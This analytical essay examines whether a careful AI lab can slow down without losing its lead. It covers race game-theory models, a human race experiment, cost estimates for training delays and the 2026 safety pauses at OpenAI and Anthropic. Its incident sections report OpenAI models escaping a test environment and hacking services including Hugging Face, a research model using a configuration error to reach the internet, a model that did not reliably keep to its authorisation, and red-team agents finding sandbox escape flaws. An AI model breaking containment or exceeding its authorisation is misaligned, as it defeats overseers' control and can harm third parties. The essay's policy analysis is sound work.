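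In the August scores, OpenAI was slightly behind Anthropic and almost four months ahead of the next developer. Without Anthropic, it could have spent months on safety without losing first place, although nothing guarantees that it would have. This thought experiment also ignores where Anthropic's staff and investors would have gone instead. Some might have joined OpenAI, and others might have started another competitor.

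The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has made the same objection with specific examples. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's list of ways Anthropic adds to the race, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the end of its unconditional pledge to pause. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying the Mythos model, aggressively filtering biology questions, clashing with the Defense Department, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them.

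Both lists can be accurate, because a company can give up revenue in one decision and speed up its rivals with another. Amodei claims that Anthropic's existence has, on net, lowered the overall risk from AI. He bases this on the company's record, and now adds that the industry also has to slow down. Nobody can check that net effect directly, because doing so would require knowing what the other labs would have done without Anthropic.

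One disagreement bears directly on whether a careful lab can slow down without losing its influence on safety. Calvin's list includes a remark he attributes to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei writes nearly the opposite in a footnote to his own essay, that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, only less powerfully. The examples above fit Amodei's view better, because job candidates can still choose a second-place company over a rival, and other labs can adopt its published methods just as easily. If he is right, a careful lab that loses first place keeps a good part of its influence over other labs' standards.

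## What race models and experiments predict

Amodei and his critics disagree about whether a careful lab calms a race by joining it, and a few years of evidence from a few companies can't settle the question. Game theorists study such questions by specifying what each developer wants and working out what it would do. Their results depend on their assumptions, but because the assumptions are explicit, it is easier to see which ones the overtaking argument relies on.

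### How much safety a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model that later authors still use as a starting point. It has three main quantities:

- *Capability* is how good a team is at building AI.
- *Safety* runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is also the probability that the team's AI works without causing a disaster.
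- *Enmity* is how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest value of capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions cost speed. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ, has enmity *e* towards its rival, as its rival has towards it, and chooses safety *s*. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, because it starts Δ behind. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ. The follower prefers to win if

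*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

The most safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to pass is therefore

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity,

up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It describes the safest of several possible outcomes. If the follower took even fewer precautions, the leader would have to match it, although the follower would regret winning on those terms.

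If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If it chose 0.8 instead, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.4 from staying behind but almost 0.5 from cutting its own safety and winning. With the same lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 at enmity 1, and the risk rises to 70 per cent. At enmity 0.3 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

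Lead and safety have the same units, so both can be expressed in months. If full precautions take ten months, a lead of 0.3 is three months. At enmity 0.5, the leader can spend six months on safety, twice its lead, because the follower spends three months on it too. At enmity 1, the follower spends no time on safety, and the leader can spend only three months.

The overtaking argument assumes that a lab can't delay for longer than its lead. In this model, that is true only if the follower thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It would also be true if the follower didn't believe in the danger, since it would see no reason to spend time on precautions. If the follower fears a disaster more than losing, the leader can delay for longer.

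### What developers know about their rivals

The leader in this example knows exactly how far ahead it is. Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. Their model spreads capabilities evenly between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability determines who wins, and teams gain little by skimping on safety.

If nobody knows anything, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x* ÷ µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *x* ÷ *n* with *n* teams. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives a safety level of µ ÷ (*e* × *n*), again up to 1. The paper's formulas for all three cases give these probabilities of disaster:

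| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once teams know their own, learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. It lowers the risk in the third row, where enmity is moderate and skimping on safety helps a team a lot. Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because the top two are then likely to be close in capability.

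In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) attribute the danger of public information to the original model's extreme assumption that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. They instead let luck play a part, and use the term *decisiveness* for how strongly a small advantage raises a team's chance of winning.

When teams learn how capable their rivals are, those that are far apart cut fewer corners, because doing so would hardly change the result, while those that are close cut more. In a very decisive race, the harm from close teams outweighs the benefit from the others. In a less decisive race, most teams respond to public information by taking more care, so publishing teams' capabilities is often safer than keeping them private.

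By this reasoning, public test scores would intensify competition between Anthropic and OpenAI, which were less than a month apart on the ECI in August 2026, and reduce it between either of them and a developer a year behind. But a trailing developer's recklessness may matter even if it loses the race. Emery and colleagues find that the race becomes more dangerous as more of the risk comes from the loser's system. Losers tend to be the teams that neglect safety, and every team has less reason to work on safety when the result also depends on other teams' efforts.

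### When firms stop

Teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real developers can watch one another and change course. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. Development raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it disappears once both have stopped.

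A firm whose rival stands still should stop developing when the percentage gain in profits from another month of development is no larger than the chance of disaster in that month. If another month would add 2 per cent to all future profits, the firm should continue if the chance of disaster is 1 per cent and stop if it is 3 per cent.

When each firm immediately sees that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then want to stop too. Competing firms still take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and possibly further, but not without limit.

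The result changes when news of a stop arrives late. Each firm wants both to stop but would rather be second, because the first to stop loses ground until the other finds out. If news travels slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own plan, and disaster is then certain. If it travels quickly enough, both firms always stop eventually, but they overshoot the stopping point by an amount comparable to the average delay.

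In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm may also suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Such a rival resembles the careless developer in the overtaking argument. If suspicion is strong, both firms race until disaster, even when both are sensible. If it is moderate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. If it is weak, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. A lab that is wrongly believed to be careless can therefore cause much of the harm that a careless lab would.

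Faster detection doesn't always help when trust is moderate. A firm then loses less by waiting to stop until it has proof that its rival has stopped, which can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early. Even faster detection restores the incentive to stop first, because the rival soon follows.

Firms can also race when they expect winning to leave them worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. To see how this can be rational, suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a disaster costs every firm 20, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, while letting a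 rival build it is worth −8. The firm therefore races, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

In that model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves resources from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the critical size the market is on.

### When slowing down pays

A permanent stop is a drastic choice, and a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives two firms milder ones. They can choose any speed from a pause to a maximum of 1, and change it whenever they like. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. A disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so after a pause the danger lasts until safety catches up, whereas a stop by both firms in *Racing to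 Ruin* ends it at once.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at the smaller rate β as its rival's rises. The outcome depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as harmful as the real, changing risk does.

| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Firms race; they can't sustain permanent pacing |
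| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the danger is not |

Racing firms move faster than pacing ones by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so both are better off racing when the hazard is below this amount. If the rival will race regardless, a firm's own extra speed adds (1 − *g*)α to its profit growth. When the hazard is above that amount, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

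One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so both equilibria exist. The leader has a small lead and is level with safety. Racing on is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit. If the leader slows down and the follower catches up and keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340. If the follower catches up and then slows down too, the same equations give the leader 0.370. Slowing first therefore loses 1.5 per cent or gains 7 per cent, depending on what the follower does next.

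Fudenberg and Koh chose these numbers for illustration, but the example shows that trying to slow down need not be ruinous. When pacing succeeds, the follower races until it catches up, and then both labs advance only as fast as safety allows, so the careful lab loses its lead but does not fall behind.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. If safety is far behind, though, a pause would be long and dangerous for most of its length, so the leader prefers to race and keep its lead.

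Pacing also becomes harder when firms hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh assume that developers keep a new model internal for a fixed time before deploying it, so a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival reacts. Between the two limits, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough. When the hazard is high throughout, they can sustain it however long the delay is. Frontier labs already keep models internal for months, but the paper's time units don't correspond to months, so labs can't use it to judge whether that is too long.

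### One lab's restraint against a common rule

Gan estimated the difference between racing and coordination in calendar time, assuming a takeoff that accelerates steeply towards the end. In Gan's model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time.

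In one model, racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both the 18 months and the 75 per cent are inputs from the AI Futures Project. The model's own results are for labs under a common rule that serves their joint interest, which take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

Delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan measures this by how much one more month of delay cuts the *cumulative hazard*, the rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A lab accepts the delay only if the cut is large enough:

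- For a racing lab, it must be at least *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.
- Under a common rule, it must be at least *r*.

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a month's head start raises a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 per cent, κ = 7.5 per cent and π = ½, the racing lab demands a cut of 8.25 percentage points, 33 times as much as under the common rule, because it ignores the two thirds of the hazard that fall on other labs and hopes to take the prize from them. The industry gains nothing when the prize moves between labs.

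Gan then held one lab to a lower research share and let its two rivals respond. The last column below follows from the paper's equations.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a rule held all three to the restrained share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
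| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.06% (the common rule's share) | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A limit that applies to only one of three labs achieves 27 to 30 per cent of what it would if it applied to all of them, slightly less than that lab's one-third share of the industry. The rivals slow down somewhat, rather than pushing harder as is commonly feared. For small amounts of restraint, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times each lab's remaining value and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly that threshold.

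Cutting research lowers the lab's expected payoff by less than its lost chance of the prize suggests, because the lab also gains from a lower risk of catastrophe. By Gan's payoff formula, cutting research to 10 per cent of compute lowers the expected payoff by only about 2 per cent, while cutting it to 0.06 per cent lowers it by about a fifth. But at 10 per cent the lab would fall ten months behind, and investors might abandon it. The formula leaves out that risk, as well as any revenue earned along the way.

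The 69-month figure is less certain than the direction of the result. At a research share of 0.06 per cent, the labs have nearly stopped capability research, so much of their remaining progress comes from the assumed growth in compute. The benefit of waiting also depends on what safety research achieves. If it achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but a racing lab's threshold for accepting delay is then seven times the common rule's instead of 33 times.

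Races between more labs are also shorter and more likely to end in catastrophe. Two racing labs take almost 28 months and have a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four or five take under 15 months and have an 81 per cent chance.

### Full openness

Gan finds that labs move more slowly when they share everything. If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from the same frontier, and none can get ahead by working faster. Each lab's research also advances everyone's models, so a lab that works faster faces all of the extra danger it creates. The threshold for accepting a month of delay falls to 0.25, the same as under a common rule.

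Removing only the reward for arriving early, while the labs keep separate frontiers, achieves less. The threshold is then 0.75, the takeoff lasts 55 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 12 per cent.

In Burtsev's simulations of recursive self-improvement, by contrast, strong sharing brought superintelligence in less than half the time that closed laboratories needed. Burtsev fixed how strongly each lab's research drives progress, so sharing could only add to progress, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose their effort and cut it once sharing has removed the reward for being early.

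Developers are far less open in practice than in Gan's ideal. They publish late and keep some research private, and both practices restore some reward for being first. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Chinese developers have released many open-weight models without visibly slowing down, but they still compete with closed labs and with one another, so their record isn't a test of the result.

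### An experiment with pairs of players

These models assume that developers calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Their main analysis used 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

Each player ran an imaginary company and raced against one other player. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player chose. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

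Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The earnings below follow from these rules for a game of average length.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of Unsafe choices after round 1 | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
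|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90 per cent than at 60, and that players with a greater general taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent condition later, and players in it chose Unsafe more often, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

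The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses. The clearest is that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 per cent.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34 per cent, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Averaged over all situations, players who were behind were no more likely to choose Unsafe than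 those who were ahead. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, though it is decent evidence that they match a rival's recklessness.

Even the copying result has little direct bearing on AI labs. The stakes were a few pounds, the players were anonymous, and each game lasted minutes. Only a winner could suffer a setback, and it hurt nobody else, whereas a lab that fears a catastrophe has to worry about its rivals' mistakes as well as its own. The statistics also show association rather than cause, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game.

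### Imitation instead of calculation

Han and other colleagues published an evolutionary model of an AI race in 2020. Players in such a model tend to copy strategies that earn more than their own, with occasional random changes, rather than calculate the best move. In the experiment, many players opened with Unsafe and then responded to their opponent, which the original version did not predict. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore used four strategies. One always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two copy the opponent's last move, one after opening with Safe and the other after opening with Unsafe.

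A player with strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp[−β(earnings of A − earnings of B)]),

where β here measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. When β is large, always choosing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent. Opening with Unsafe and then copying does best at 60, and opening with Safe and then copying does best at 90. This implies much safer play at 90 per cent than at 60, but the players behaved almost identically in the two conditions.

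The model fits the data best when β is only 0.01. At that value, a player has a 62 per cent chance of switching to a strategy that earns 50 units more, which is not much better than a coin toss. The model therefore fits well partly because it makes players' choices very noisy. Its strategies also don't react to being ahead or behind, so it can explain copying but doesn't test the effect of falling behind.

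### Why the models disagree

The disagreement about information comes mainly from whether developers can respond to what they learn. Armstrong and colleagues let teams act only once, so a leader that discovers a close rival can only cut its safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms act repeatedly, so a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and the fear of restarting the race discourages cheating. The repeated model fits AI labs better, because they compete over years and see at least some of what their rivals do. The copying in the experiment also suggests that people respond to each other, but that they copy recklessness as easily as restraint.

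Gan is pessimistic about one lab's restraint for a similar reason. In his model, each lab chooses a research share once and keeps it, so no lab can offer to stay slow for as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh allow such offers and find that two firms can pace themselves without an outside authority if the danger is great enough. But about a dozen developers are within roughly a year and a half of the front, and a promise to slow down if everyone else does is harder to keep when any of them could break it.

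Most of these models also assume that all developers judge the danger alike, whereas the overtaking argument is about a developer that judges it differently. Only *Racing to Ruin* includes such a developer directly, as a rival that may never stop, and in that model low trust is enough to make every equilibrium end in disaster.

Real developers learn from one another partially and with a delay, but none of the models includes this. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently, and Fudenberg and Koh let a firm advance only through its own work. Adding copying to Armstrong and colleagues' model would shrink the leader's lead and therefore reduce its safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower that depended on the leader's progress would gain less by continuing to race while the leader slowed.

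Gan covers only the extremes, in which labs share nothing or share everything immediately. One of his variations roughly approximates the middle, because if half of every head start leaked to rivals, being early would be worth about half as much. When he halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the three racing labs take 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent. The Institute for Progress estimated that distillation recovers about half of the American lead over China, so a leak of that size is plausible between American and Chinese labs. It is less plausible between Anthropic and OpenAI, which rely much less on copying each other and have the most to gain from being a few weeks early.

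## What slowing down costs a lab, estimated and observed

A lab can delay its work at several points, although slowing down is a single choice in the race models. It can hold back a finished model, start a training run later than planned, or slow down the research behind all its later models. A six-week delay reduces the lab's lead by a different amount in each case, because different parts of the lab keep working in the meantime.

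A lab that holds back a finished model can still improve it and use it for research. The lab gives up sales and its place in public rankings, but its research suffers only if the lost revenue leaves it with fewer chips. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models from the public since April 2026 but still took first place on the ECI in June with another model, Claude Fable 5.

Public rankings can shift sharply when a model becomes unavailable. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis (2026), which combines the results of its AI model tests into an Intelligence Index, scored Anthropic's Fable 5 at 60, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 55. But the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so customers couldn't use it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in available models fell from five points to one, although its researchers knew as much as before.

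Postponing a training run sets a lab back more, because the next model arrives later. But researchers keep running experiments during the delay, so the run uses better methods when it begins. If methods become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a run that starts six weeks late needs about 12 per cent less compute to reach the same level. The lab can also use the waiting chips for other experiments or to serve customers.

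Slowing the research itself sets a lab back the most, because every later improvement arrives late. When AI does part of the research, the delay also means that this AI is weaker than it would have been, which slows the lab further.

### Estimates for postponed runs and waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone a pretraining run by six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text.) Anthropic would also try out a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to build its successor. A day later, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much progress a lab would lose from these delays and from the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

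| Delay | What arrives later | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

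The six-week postponement sets the lab back only a little because it happens once and research continues throughout. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the setback, but even a setback of a full week would be only a sixth of the postponement.

Every new model is subject to a waiting period, so the AI that helps with a lab's research is always at least two weeks out of date. This hardly matters until models improve quickly enough that a two-week-old model is much worse than the newest one, which is probably why the lab's loss doubles between the first milestone and the second.

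All these figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for 60 to 90 days also assume that the waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. A lab that could pass off an improved model as a minor update would lose less time and therefore gain less safety.

If Anthropic's leads stayed as they were in August (three weeks ahead of OpenAI and just over four months ahead of the next developer), postponing one run would not change the order. If only Anthropic followed a 14-day waiting period, it would lose first place by the time AI could do nearly all white-collar work. With a 90-day waiting period, the third developer would pass it too.

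A delay that barely reduces a lab's lead also gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare. If delaying a training run by six weeks makes dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later, the lab has six more weeks to get ready for the run, but the rest of the world has only three more days to get ready for the capabilities. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the delays a lab can make alone without losing its lead are far too short.

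### Why half the research does not take twice as long

Gan's model gives the cost of slowing research for the whole of a takeoff. A lab at full speed, with half its compute in capability research, finishes in 18 months. If it puts in only a quarter of its compute, it takes 22.1 months. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so half the compute gives 71 per cent of the speed.
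2. The lab's total compute doubles every six months. At a fixed research share, its research speed therefore doubles every year, even before counting any help from better models.
3. Getting through the takeoff requires a fixed amount of research. The amount a lab does in 18 months at full speed is proportional to 2^(18/12) − 1, or 1.83.
4. At 71 per cent of the speed, the lab has to continue until 2^(T/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 ÷ 0.707, or 2.59. This happens when T is 22.1 months.

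For any research share *x*, in per cent of compute,

months to finish = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 ÷ *x*)).

| Research share | Months to finish | Delay | Delay if it were proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | none | none |
| 45% | 18.6 | 0.6 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 22.1 | 4.1 months | 18 months |
| 12.5% | 26.6 | 8.6 months | 54 months |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 months | 162 months |

If research speed were proportional to compute, and compute did not grow, halving the research share would double the time to 36 months. If speed is instead proportional to the square root of compute, the time falls to 25.5 months. Including growth in compute reduces it further, to 22.1 months, because the slower lab reaches each level of capability later, when it has more chips. Help from better models drops out of the formula, since a slow lab and a fast one get the same help at the same level of capability.

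Under the same equations, a lab that stops all capability research for the first month of the 18-month takeoff finishes only 11 days late, because it makes up the missed work later with more chips. A lab that stops for the last month finishes 29 days late. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months, so pauses use up the most lead when they are most needed.

The formula assumes that a lab's compute keeps growing at the same rate no matter how much the lab slows down, so the real delay would be longer if investors left after the lab fell behind.

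### Five delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed work for safety reasons more than once in the second half of 2026. The table shows their ranks on the Intelligence Index before and after each delay. Artificial Analysis revised the index several times that year, so comparing ranks is more reliable than comparing scores from different months.

| Lab | When | What it delayed | Place before | Place after |
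|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced 18 August | RL training of models meant for release | 1 point behind Anthropic | Level with Anthropic in first place |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL training | 1 point ahead of OpenAI | Level with OpenAI in first place |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Level with Anthropic in first place | Behind Anthropic |
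| OpenAI | From late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behind Anthropic | Behind Anthropic and Google |
| Anthropic | Announced 30 November | One pretraining run and the research use of new models | First | Too early to tell |

### OpenAI's August pause

In July OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume.

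OpenAI described a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

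OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify either. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could work on its defences.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If the same overhead applied to all of a lab's research compute, Gan's formula would give a delay of one month over the takeoff, compared with five days for a complete two-week stop at the start. The real overhead is smaller because training uses a lot of compute that doesn't need this monitoring, but the overhead doesn't end as a pause does.

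OpenAI kept its place despite the pause. In mid-July Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, one point behind Claude Fable 5. On 9 September Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra had tied for first place with Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 and cost about 40 per cent as much per task.

As far as outsiders can tell, customers did not leave either. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by 11 September people were using Astra so heavily that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. This is evidence of demand for Astra, but it doesn't show OpenAI's revenue or how many customers it would have had without the pause.

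This is weak evidence that pauses are harmless, because OpenAI had built most of Astra before it slowed down. By 7 August the model was capable enough for OpenAI to treat it as a possible critical risk. Any lost training would mainly affect later models, and it would be hard to detect even there, because two weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace is about half a point on the ECI, much less than the error on a leading model's score.

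Competitors did not slow down to match. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the two companies that week. By early September Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, which beat every Google model on the Intelligence Index but did not beat Astra. OpenAI did not expect others to wait while it slowed down. Its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, had told reporters that he felt great urgency to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI, Axios reported.

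### When both leaders slow down

Anthropic also had safety incidents that summer. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The top two labs had therefore both slowed parts of their work at about the same time. The overtaking argument is about a lab that slows down while its closest rival does not, so the tie in September is a poor test of it.

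Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. But the labs had no formal agreement to slow down, and Meta was not restrained even informally.

Siegler also lists cynical explanations for the pauses. The labs might have wanted to shut out competitors or limit spending before going public, or they might have run out of compute. If a compute shortage was the reason, the pauses set the labs back less than it seems, because they could not have used those weeks fully anyway. OpenAI did run short in September, but the shortage Siddiqui describes came after the pause, from demand for Astra. The escapes in July are enough to explain the timing of the pauses.

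### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause was broader but shorter. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October.

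OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. It has also patched weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found in a separate review, though neither had verified those fixes. Eleven days were enough for useful security work, but security flaws are much easier to find and fix than a model's tendency to look for such flaws.

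OpenAI kept releasing models during the pause. It released GPT-6 Sol and replaced it seven days later, on 29 September, with GPT-6.1 Sol, which Artificial Analysis described as having nearly Astra's level of intelligence. A lab with finished models in reserve can stop training for a week or two without its customers noticing.

By the end of the month Anthropic had nonetheless moved ahead, with Claude Opus 5.5 first on the Intelligence Index and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second. The pause can hardly have caused this, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, only two days after OpenAI stopped training.

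OpenAI has since made some delay routine. Altman said that it now prepares a safety case, a written argument that a run is safe enough, before any major RL run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he accepts that this slows OpenAI down and thinks it is well worth the delay. A lab loses no lead time if staff can write the safety case while they prepare the run, but if the run has to wait, it can lose up to the full time the case takes to write.

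### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

Of the five delays, this one seems to fit the overtaking argument best. OpenAI shared first place on the index in early September. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second. Google then released a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives its score as 61, the third highest on the index, which left OpenAI without a model in the top three.

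Neon reached 61 only at its highest thinking setting, where it spends the most time on each problem. In Google's own comparison, reported in Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57. Opus 5.5 beat Neon on two tests of coding and computer work. Google was therefore clearly ahead of what OpenAI was selling in that class and about level with Anthropic.

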